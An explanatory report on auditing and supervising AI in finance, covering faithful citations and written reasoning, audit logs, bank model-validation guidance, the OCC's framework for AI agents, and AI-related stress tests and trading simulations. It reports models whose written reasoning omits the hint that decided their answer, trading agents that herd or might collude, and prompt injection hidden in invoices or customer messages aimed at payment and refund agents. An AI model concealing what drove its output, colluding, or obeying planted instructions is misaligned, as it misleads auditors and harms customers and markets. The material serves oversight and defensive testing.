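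ONC has only weak evidence that the attributes go unused. The duty to provide them had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to abolish it, and hospitals have little reason to announce that their purchasing committees read them. Still, many healthcare organisations were using Epic's first sepsis model months after its attributes became available. Some may have been waiting to upgrade, but the continued use suggests that information alone rarely makes hospitals abandon a weak tool.

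Even if ONC is right about clinicians, it could have dropped the duty to show them the attributes and kept a duty to give that information to purchasers. Hospitals now have to ask for it in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's terms.

The final rule also kept the criteria for tamper-resistant audit logs. ONC had proposed to remove all the programme's privacy and security criteria, although it considered keeping the log criteria because they help to expose fraud. Pennic reports that the final rule preserved the basic privacy and security requirements. The logs record what people do with patient information, but they need not contain the model version, the prompt or the retrieved documents.

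### Model explanations as audit evidence

An LLM can cite a document that had no effect on its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations, which support the statement, from faithful ones, which the model actually relied on. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful. In these cases, the model had apparently answered from its training and attached a matching document afterwards.

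The reasoning that a model writes before its answer has a similar weakness. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the study of questions about company accounts described earlier found the same weakness in newer ones. An auditor who reads only the log of a model's reasoning could miss the fact that decided the case.

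Even a simple scoring formula may not give a single reason for a refusal. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with 100 or more risk points, and an applicant has 60 for debt and 50 for missed payments. Removing either would have led to approval, so the lender can truthfully name either one as the reason. With more complicated models, lenders often use software that approximates how each fact affected the score, and the approximation may be wrong.

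For many purposes, it does not matter whether a citation is faithful. If a current guideline supports the recommended dose, a doctor can rely on the recommendation regardless of how the model arrived at it. The model's actual reason matters when it could make a decision unlawful, for example if the model flagged someone because of their nationality.

To find out what influenced a model's output, the auditor should change the input and observe the result. Suppose a model recommends an investigation in 90 of 100 runs when a file gives one nationality, and in 60 of 100 when only the nationality is changed. Nationality affected the recommendation, even if the model's written reasoning never mentions it. Equal rates would be less conclusive, because other facts in the file, such as a recent move, may still act as proxies for nationality. Auditors can also remove a cited document and check whether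 the answer changes.

Organisations should still store the model's written reasoning, but as part of the output rather than as proof of how the model reached it. If the reasoning mentions a claimant's nationality, the auditor has a strong lead, but an innocent explanation is only weak evidence that the model worked properly.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete decision log contains medical notes, payslips and family details, so a thief who obtained it would get them all. It also lets managers monitor how quickly each employee works. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. But if the log is stored as a hash chain, deleting an entry makes the log look as if someone has tampered with it.

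Engineers can avoid this conflict by putting only the hash of each document in the chain and storing the document elsewhere. The agency can then delete the document without breaking the chain. However, someone could still recover a short entry, such as a date of birth, from its hash, because a century contains only about 36,500 dates and a computer can hash them all in a moment to find the match. The system should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete the number together with the record.

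Vendors may object that a full log would reveal their prompts or the design of their models. But much of the record consists of the agency's own inputs, the outputs and its employees' actions, which the agency can store without revealing those secrets. If a prompt is confidential, the vendor can give the agency a hash of it when it starts using the prompt. If a court later orders disclosure, it can use the hash to check whether the vendor has produced the same text. An auditor could also inspect the prompt under a confidentiality agreement, though a claimant who may not see the prompt would still have to trust the auditor. The agency needs to put these terms in the contract before it buys the system.

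Once the agency deletes the documents, however, nobody can reconstruct the decision. It should therefore keep the full record at least until the deadline for an appeal has passed and any appeal is over. Patterns of discrimination may emerge only later, so the agency may also want to keep a small sample of cases for longer, with names removed. Even without names, a detailed benefits file can identify a family, so the agency would have to restrict access to the sample and set a date for deleting it.

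## How banks validate models and what supervisors ask

Good records let an outsider reconstruct a decision, but they can't show that the model behind it was sound. Someone with the right skills has to test the model, and banks have long experience of this. They use models to approve loans, value investments, detect fraud and decide how much capital to hold against losses. In 2011, US supervisors expanded their earlier advice on checking models into guidance on all aspects of managing model risk. They replaced that guidance in April 2026.

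Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversee state-chartered banks.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued the 2011 guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017 with small changes, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces the text. The agencies defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models.

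The main safeguard was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The agencies said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst who finds a serious error but can't delay the launch has competence without influence. A developer whose bonus depends on the launch may have competence and influence but little incentive to look for errors. The agencies suggested looking for evidence of influence in a pattern of cases where validation had led the bank to change a model or its use.

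Supervisors did not expect a model's users to challenge it hard enough. A sales team that earns commission on each loan will complain if the model refuses too many applicants, but has little reason to complain if it approves too many. Validators should therefore have no stake in whether the model passes.

The guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year. A review could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still good enough, without a new full validation. Internal auditors separately checked whether validators were objective, competent and on time, and whether the bank's list of models was complete. Auditors who had carried out validation themselves were not supposed to assess the overall framework.

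The guidance was never legally binding, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as if it were.

### What the agencies changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the replacement guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In its press release, the OCC (2026) linked the change to an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a shift towards broad principles that leave banks considerable discretion.

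| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | The same idea, but only for "complex" methods |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, including on pay | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Extreme inputs and stress tests of models | Recommended | Not mentioned |
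| Contingency plan for losing a vendor's model | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Size of bank | No general threshold, though the FDIC set one of $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |

The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank refuses to lend to anyone with more than three missed payments because a manager chose that number, the rule is not a model, however many people it affects. It is less clear whether the rule is a model if analysts derived the number from a statistical study of past borrowers.

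The guidance may still be relevant to banks below the $30 billion threshold if they use many complex models or engage in activities beyond ordinary community banking. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the threshold matches the limit below which the OCC treats a bank as a community bank.

How much checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Models whose purpose is to help a bank manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. A model that prices $20 billion of mortgages would be material on both grounds. If a model only selects customers for a marketing leaflet, the bank may need to do little more than keep it on a list and watch for changes in its use.

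The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A large bank might therefore class a model for $5 million of small personal loans as immaterial, even if the model's errors lead it to refuse loans to thousands of honest applicants. Laws against discrimination in lending still apply to that model. Materiality here measures a model's importance to the bank, so a lender that also wants to know how often it wrongs applicants has to measure that separately.

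The OCC and the FDIC have promised not to criticise banks merely for departing from the new guidance. In August they also set standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. This could make it harder for an examiner to object to a sparse validation report at a profitable bank. Missing documentation is sometimes only a paperwork lapse, but it can also be the first sign that nobody tested the model properly.

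### How a bank validates a credit model

Both versions of the guidance divide validation into assessing a model's conceptual soundness, analyzing its outcomes and continuing to monitor it. Suppose a bank has a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year.

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design and the evidence for it, including why the developers chose its variables and whether the training data resemble current applicants. Lineage records help the validator check the training data. Complicated machine-learning models can be hard to explain in terms of economic theory, so the 2026 guidance accepts that measuring how interpretable a model is or comparing it with other models may be more practical. If a simple formula ranks borrowers almost as well, the validator can ask what the bank gains from using the more complicated model.

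In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's estimates with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, so the bank expected about 60 defaults, but 85 borrowers defaulted. If defaults were independent, the chance of seeing at least that many would be only about one in 1,000, so the model probably underestimates the risk. However, borrowers often default together, for example when a large local employer closes, which makes high totals less surprising. The validator therefore has to investigate the cause before concluding that the formula is wrong.

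The AUC would not reveal this problem, because it measures only how well a model ranks borrowers. If every estimate were half as high as it should be, the ranking would still be correct, but the bank would charge too little interest to cover its losses. The 2011 guidance recommended a range of tests for this reason.

It also asked banks to analyse overrides, the cases where staff reject the model's output. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would refuse, and the model estimates their average default risk at 12%. That implies 24 defaults, but only eight occur. The officers may have information that the model lacks, such as an applicant's recent move to a better job, and the developers could add it. The result would not justify ignoring the model in other cases, because officers override it only when they think they know better. The 2026 guidance no longer mentions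 overrides, but a bank that records them can still do this analysis with little effort.

### Monitoring with the population stability index

A bank with a one-year default model has to wait a year to learn whether each estimate was right. The 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures for the meantime. One example is the share of borrowers who miss their first payment. Banks can also check whether the mix of applicants has changed. Many use the population stability index (PSI) for this, though neither version of the guidance names it.

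To calculate the PSI, an analyst divides applicants into score bands and compares each band's actual share with the share expected from the data used to build the model:

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected).

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
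| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06. Contributions never cancel out, because a band that shrinks has a negative difference and a negative logarithm, whose product is positive. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and a higher value suggests a major shift. By this rule, the bank would take no action.

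Yet the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half. If the bank refuses everyone in that band, it now refuses 30% of applicants instead of 20%. Even if the high-risk band doubled to 40% and the low-risk band fell to 30%, the PSI would be 0.24, just short of a major shift under the rule of thumb. The cut-offs are conventions that aren't based on how the bank uses the scores, so it should set its own limits for the changes that matter to its business.

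The number of applicants matters too. With ten equal bands and only 100 recent applicants, the PSI will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if the underlying population hasn't changed. A small branch that follows the rule of thumb will therefore investigate many false alarms. With 100,000 applicants, a PSI of 0.06 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The index also doesn't measure accuracy. In a recession, defaults might double while the mix of scores stays the same, and the PSI would be zero. Conversely, a new advertising campaign may attract riskier applicants and raise the PSI even though the model estimates their risk correctly. An analyst who sees a high PSI should therefore look at each input separately and compare early records of repayment with the model's estimates. For a model that has become less accurate, the 2026 guidance mentions adjusting it, rebuilding it or adding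 an overlay, which is a correction to its output. For example, the bank could multiply all default estimates by 1.4 while it develops a replacement.

### Extreme inputs, stress and attack

The two versions of the guidance differ most on tests under difficult conditions. In 2011, the agencies recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a tester makes small changes to the inputs and checks that the output doesn't jump unexpectedly. They also wanted banks to test extreme input values and scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations", and called this work model stress testing. It examines one model, unlike a stress test of a whole bank, which estimates the losses from an event such as a severe recession.

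Suppose a credit model divides an applicant's debts by their income. If the applicant has no income, the calculation fails and the software records the missing result as zero. The model then treats the applicant as having no debts and approves the loan. A test on ordinary applicants might never include this case, but a tester who deliberately enters an income of zero would find the error in minutes.

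The 2026 guidance suggests testing on new data and later periods, comparing different assumptions and checking data quality. It also mentions outlier analysis as a way to examine outcomes, but not extreme inputs, sensitivity analysis or stress tests of models. Banks can still do all of these, and may do so because the guidance advises matching rigour to a model's complexity and materiality. But when a business manager objects to the cost, validators can no longer cite current guidance that explicitly mentions these tests.

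Even the 2011 tests were not adversarial. An income of $10 million is extreme and easy to notice, whereas a dishonest broker might change $58,000 to $61,000 because he has learned from earlier applications that this is enough for approval. To find that weakness, a tester has to search for plausible false applications that the model approves. The 2011 guidance also called for banks to prevent unauthorised changes to a model's code and log all changes, which protects against some tampering but would not stop the broker, because he changes only the application.

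In a May 2026 risk report, the OCC warned that AI can facilitate fraud and make cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). A bank's security specialists may already test its computer systems against such attacks, but they need to work with the model validators, because the broker's applications would look normal to a security team that didn't know how the credit model used them.

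### Models from vendors

Banks buy many models whose code and training data they cannot see. In 2011, the agencies advised banks to obtain evidence from the vendor about the model's design, tests and limitations, and then to validate their own use of it. If the vendor kept details secret, the agencies advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

The 2026 guidance still treats validation of vendor products as important. It recommends that a bank understand the model's design, data and performance, and keep comparing the model's estimates with actual outcomes. The bank's own outcomes matter most, because a credit score that was accurate in a vendor's tests on borrowers across the country could still perform poorly for a lender that mainly serves farmers, whose income varies with the harvest.

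The agencies no longer advise banks to plan for the loss of a vendor's model. Sullivan & Cromwell suggests that banks that rely significantly on vendors consider this change carefully. If a vendor goes out of business, a lender without a substitute may be unable to assess applications the next business day, even if the model was well validated.

### The OCC's framework for AI

Because the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, the OCC's examiners had no document specific to an LLM that answers customers or an agent that moves money. On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for them in Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI, taken from a recent executive order. OCC staff prepared the framework with AI's help, and a human reviewed and approved it.

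The framework has 16 components grouped into six pillars. The table applies the pillars to an invented agent that refunds disputed card payments of up to $50.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | The agent may issue refunds but may not close accounts |
| Risk | The consequences of an unsuitable output or action | Fraudsters receive refunds, or honest customers don't |
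| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment software blocks refunds above $50 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | A named manager reviews complaints and error rates |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers from them | Staff can stop the agent and handle disputes themselves |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls continue to work | Testers try to obtain a $500 refund |

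The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing the tiers on the possible consequences, how much power the bank gives the AI and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Other factors include whether an action is reversible and how sensitive the data are, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

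This is a better starting point for agents than the definition of a model in the April guidance. If the bank raised the refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the software would be no more complex, but a mistake could cost a hundred times as much. The number of transactions matters too. If the bank monitors only large payments, an agent could wrongly issue 10,000 refunds of $50, a total of $500,000, before anyone notices.

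The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank might require approval for the first 500 refunds and then switch to monitoring, but monitoring works only if the person can stop the agent quickly enough to limit the damage.

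The assurance pillar includes three components: testing; documentation and auditability; and internal audit and independent challenge. Together they take up only about two pages, too few for a detailed test protocol. Morrison Foerster report that the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on materiality. A sensible programme for the refund agent would include ordinary disputes, incomplete disputes, and messages with hidden instructions to exceed the limit. The framework's treatment of cybersecurity supports testing such messages, since it counts an agent's permissions and access to tools as part of what an attacker can exploit.

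An auditor might also look for other components. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what the system is for, who can use it, which data and systems it can access and when a person has to review its actions. The bank's data controls may extend to prompts, outputs and logs, and its monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. An auditor could compare the documented permissions with the agent's real ones, then check a sample of refunds from the log to see whether the required reviews took place.

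The words "may" and "could" are deliberate. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably study it anyway to prepare for their examiners' questions. The history of the 2011 guidance suggests that suggestions can become requirements, although the agencies now state more clearly that they are not.

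The OCC's framework also covers only part of the banking system. State examiners have had their own guide since September 2026, so the document an examiner uses depends partly on who chartered the bank.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The statement's definition of a model allows non-numerical outputs, so it can cover some LLMs that the US guidance excludes. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk, but none is specifically about deliberate attacks.

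Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. A Canadian bank therefore can't exclude a system from its model controls just because the system is generative.

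In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed separate guidelines for AI that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. They address topics including evaluation and testing, fairness, human oversight and dependence on vendors. The proposal included a 12-month transition period after the final version is issued. In the EU, by contrast, credit scoring of individuals falls under a general law on AI.

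### Should the US guidance have excluded generative AI?

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changes quickly. That decision is defensible because methods designed for credit models often don't fit an LLM. A letter to a customer has no measurable outcome to back-test, and even an annual review would be too slow for a model that the vendor updates every month. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, and examiners enforced it as if it were law. If the agencies had issued detailed guidance on LLMs in April, banks might have had to keep running outdated tests long after better ones existed.

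Critics object that the agencies removed the old framework without providing a new one. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests, monitors and challenges its generative AI, so banks will need an answer even though they are free to choose their approach. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, stresses that banks are among the main targets of criminals and remain responsible for the risks.

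The guidance supports the critics on responsibility, because it tells banks to use their wider risk management to decide on controls for anything it doesn't cover. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to check whether these systems operate safely. The disagreement is therefore about how much banks need to know in advance about what will satisfy an examiner. A large bank can hire specialists to design its own tests, but a small one may rely on the vendor's assurances or avoid useful technology because it can't predict how an examiner will respond.

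The agencies could have postponed advice on test methods and still applied the general principles to generative AI. Any system benefits from a clear statement of purpose, independent critical review and evidence from the vendor. The OCC's framework partly reflects this, since it treats some model risk management principles as instructive for generative AI. In April, the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request would only collect comments, so it would be just the first step towards common guidance.

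The exclusion is also hard to apply when a bank combines different kinds of AI. Suppose an LLM reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the credit model and excludes the LLM. But the quality of a model's inputs affects its risk, so the validator still has to find out how often the LLM misreads a payslip. Bank staff could check 500 payslips by hand, including blurred copies and some from people with two jobs, and count how many errors would have changed a lending decision.

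## Stress tests of banks and markets for AI risk

Supervisors use stress tests to find out whether a bank could survive a deep recession, or what would happen to share prices if the bank's trading software and everyone else's sold on the same afternoon. A bank can't answer these questions by checking 500 payslips, which only shows how often its own software makes mistakes. In January 2026, a committee of the UK Parliament called for stress tests specifically about AI.

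### How a supervisory stress test works

A supervisor writes a severe but plausible scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third. Each bank estimates its losses and earnings in that scenario, and the supervisor checks those estimates or makes its own. The main result is the bank's capital ratio at the worst point of the scenario. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and the ratio divides it by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

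Suppose a bank has £12 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 12%. In the scenario it loses £6 billion on loans and £1 billion on trading, and earns £2 billion from its ordinary business, so its capital falls to £7 billion. Its borrowers also become riskier, which raises its risk-weighted assets to £110 billion and lowers its capital ratio to 6.4%. If the supervisor wants at least 7%, the bank is £0.7 billion short and may have to raise capital or stop paying dividends.

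A red team tries to make a system fail. A stress test assumes that something bad has happened, such as a recession, and measures whether the bank can bear the cost. The event need not involve a failure of the bank's systems. Passing one kind of test therefore does not mean that a bank would pass the other. For example, a bank with plenty of capital might pass a stress test even though any fraudster can fool its credit model.

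### When every model passes and all of them sell

Ten banks hold the same bonds, and each uses an AI model that sells some of them when the price falls. At one bank, a validator finds that for every 1% fall, the model sells enough to lower the price by another 0.08%. Each further fall causes more selling, but the total fall is only 1% ÷ (1 − 0.08), or about 1.09%, so the validator reasonably approves the model.

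The other nine validators do the same. But when all ten models respond to the same price, each 1% fall causes a further 0.8% fall, so an initial 1% fall grows to 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5%. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation study of AI investment advice, uses this formula for a simple market where the price moves in proportion to the amount sold. In the paper's fuller model, large orders move the price less than proportionally, so such spirals tend to limit themselves.

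An ordinary stress test would also miss the problem if the supervisor fixed the path of bond prices in advance, because the banks' own sales could not change it. The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario is a better format for this. In the first one, which ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms said how they would react to a market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect and asked them to respond again.

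Synchronised selling is older than AI. Kohli recounts that before the crash of October 1987, investors managed $60–90 billion of shares under formulas that triggered sales as prices fell. AI could make synchronised selling more common if many firms rely on the same few models. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in November of heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers, though it treated this reliance as a source of operational risk.

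### The dispute between Parliament and the Bank of England

The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks". It also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers are accountable for.

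Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, answered on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the "wait and see" label. She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, but did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank was already analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, and would use the results in its broader stress tests. It was also working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign counterparts to simulate trading agents and find out when they might herd, meaning buy or sell together.

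The FCA's reply was largely a list of existing work, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). It cited a 2024 statement on how its rules apply to AI, a service where firms can experiment with AI, and a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance. Regulation Tomorrow's summary mentions no commitment to the guidance the committee wanted by 31 December. The 2024 statement can hardly count as that guidance, because it was already more than a year old when the committee called for more.

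The Bank's public warnings became stronger over the year. In June, Breeden said that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all reacted to a shock in the same way (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". In November, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

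On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers there to be limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of respondents used agents that could act within defined restrictions and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

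The Bank has several exercises under way or planned. The details come from Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) and the BIS's project announcement, *Project Logos* (2026).

| Exercise | Role of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Current system-wide scenario, on private markets | AI company valuations fall during a global recession | Ends in 2027 |
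| Next system-wide scenario | AI turmoil is one option | Undecided in October |
| 2027 cyber and operational stress test | The most advanced AI models contribute to disruption of financial services | Planned |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Several cyber incidents involving advanced AI happen at once | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| Project Logos | LLMs manage portfolios in a simulated market | Ongoing |

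The list supports Breeden's claim that the Bank isn't just waiting. But a scenario in which AI companies fall in value tests banks' exposure to an industry, and firms could suffer heavily from it without using any AI. The cyber exercises cover disruption to services such as payments. The committee asked about market shocks that AI causes, and only Project Logos, a research project, addresses these directly. Unless the Bank chooses AI for its next system-wide exercise, it will have met the committee's main request only in part.

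### What simulations of trading agents have found

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three LLMs trade and then put software agents that behave like them into a simulated market. Each model received each of 108 descriptions of a stock's recent price and the investor's position three times. When there was no news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the investor had already lost money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the investor was losing money.

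The simulated market had one stock, worth $100, and traders who bought whenever it became cheap. Without agents, a large programme of sales lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the US "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. The agents, which nobody had attacked or tricked, each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The price fell by 17.3% with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek and by 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents, while Luna agents made no difference.

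Faster decisions deepened the fall in price, which reached 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute. Two rules outside the LLM together reduced the fall to 9.2%: one froze new orders after a sharp drop, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. When the agents decided every four minutes, either rule was enough on its own. But when agents sold their shares automatically at a 3% loss, which many investors would call prudent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own limits.

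These results apply to a thinly traded stock, where selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. The share prices of large companies are much harder to move. The models' behaviour in each situation is based on only nine answers, although resampling those answers kept the 17.3% figure between 15.8% and 18.1%.

Kohli simulated a broader market of 20 large US stocks, using real returns from 1990 to 2022. Its trading agents followed fixed rules and were not LLMs. Half reduced their holdings when prices became volatile, and three in ten halved their holdings after a 15% loss. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that managed 10% of the market deepened a 39.7% fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they reduced the final fall by about 1.5 percentage points, because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest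 point.

Kohli also tested remedies by measuring how much each reduced the worst five-day falls that the agents caused. Spreading clients evenly across ten AI providers had no measurable effect. Giving agents different risk thresholds reduced these falls by 52%, and combining this with slower trading and a cap on the agents' daily trades reduced them by 63%.

Wang and Saxena's results seem to contradict the first finding, since mixing the three LLMs reduced the fall in their market from 17.3% to 12.8%. The difference probably comes from which part of the system triggers selling. Kohli's AI models mostly choose between stocks, and shared risk rules make the agents leave the market together. Wang and Saxena's market has only one stock, and the LLM itself decides whether to sell. To judge the danger, a supervisor therefore first has to find out which part of each firm's system gives the order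 to sell, because counting AI providers isn't enough.

LLMs may not herd more than people. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which LLM agents herded less than human participants and relied mostly on their own information. Another study it covers found that models copy analysts' ratings when the prompt includes them. If every firm's agents read the same ratings, this copying could outweigh the independence seen in the laboratory, but nobody has tested which tendency dominates in live markets.

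Project Logos might help settle this. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will compare LLM portfolio managers with rule-based ones under controlled conditions. BIS also wants to examine how agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour, and it plans to publish a report on the project's first version.

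### Attack tests on live systems under DORA and CBEST

Financial firms also have to find out whether criminals or hostile states could break into their systems. In a threat-led penetration test, specialists study who is likely to attack a particular firm and how, then imitate those attackers on its live systems.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes these tests compulsory for firms that the authorities select. They are mostly firms whose failure would hurt others, such as large banks, insurers, exchanges and payment companies. A selected firm must run a test at least every three years, though its supervisor can change the interval. A test has four main steps:

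1. A small team inside the firm chooses which critical functions to test, and the authority approves the choice.
2. An outside company gathers intelligence on likely attackers and proposes scenarios.
3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks without the knowledge of the staff who defend the systems.
4. Attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the firm plans how to fix the weaknesses.

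The authority then confirms that the test met the requirements. The largest eurozone banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff, but they need outside testers for at least every third test.

The UK's equivalent, CBEST, dates from 2014 and has similar phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. The Bank of England and the FCA choose firms as part of their supervision, and may also ask for a test after an incident. No law sets a fixed interval between tests. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do.

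Both schemes can cover AI, though neither requires a separate test of it. If a bank uses an LLM agent to release payments, the agent supports a critical function, so the testers can attack it, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice. They may also leave it alone if threat intelligence suggests that attackers are more likely to use stolen passwords. Three years is a long time between tests of software that the vendor may update every month, so a bank would need to repeat the AI part itself. DORA allows several firms to test a shared provider together, which could suit banks that depend on the same AI vendor.

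Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out the case of the ten banks, because all ten models can sell without anyone breaking into anything. The same limit applies to most advice for individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, worked in 2026 on sound practices for AI. Business Quarter reports 12 practices, covering areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The Board can't bind firms or countries, so the practices will have force only where national supervisors adopt them. They could still help supervisors ask firms in different countries for comparable evidence, which a test of global markets would need.

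### Would an AI-specific stress test work?

The Treasury Committee's proposal leaves the hardest design choices open, beginning with the scenario. Nobody has seen a market crash caused by LLM agents, so any scenario involves guesswork. Bank stress tests have never needed an accurate forecast, but they lose their value if they omit the event people fear most. Two large Irish banks passed the EU-wide test of July 2010, and Ireland needed an international rescue that November. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and needed a rescue in October. Neither test included a default by a eurozone government, although investors feared one. Similarly, an AI test that covers only cyberattacks and falling technology shares would do little to reassure anyone about herding.

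Supervisors also can't simply replay an old crisis, because an LLM may have learned about it in training. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false 2013 report of an attack on the White House, which had briefly moved share prices. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the report named Barack Obama, and many of its other replies identified the hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. An agent that recognises March 2020 might similarly buy at the bottom because its training data covered the recovery.

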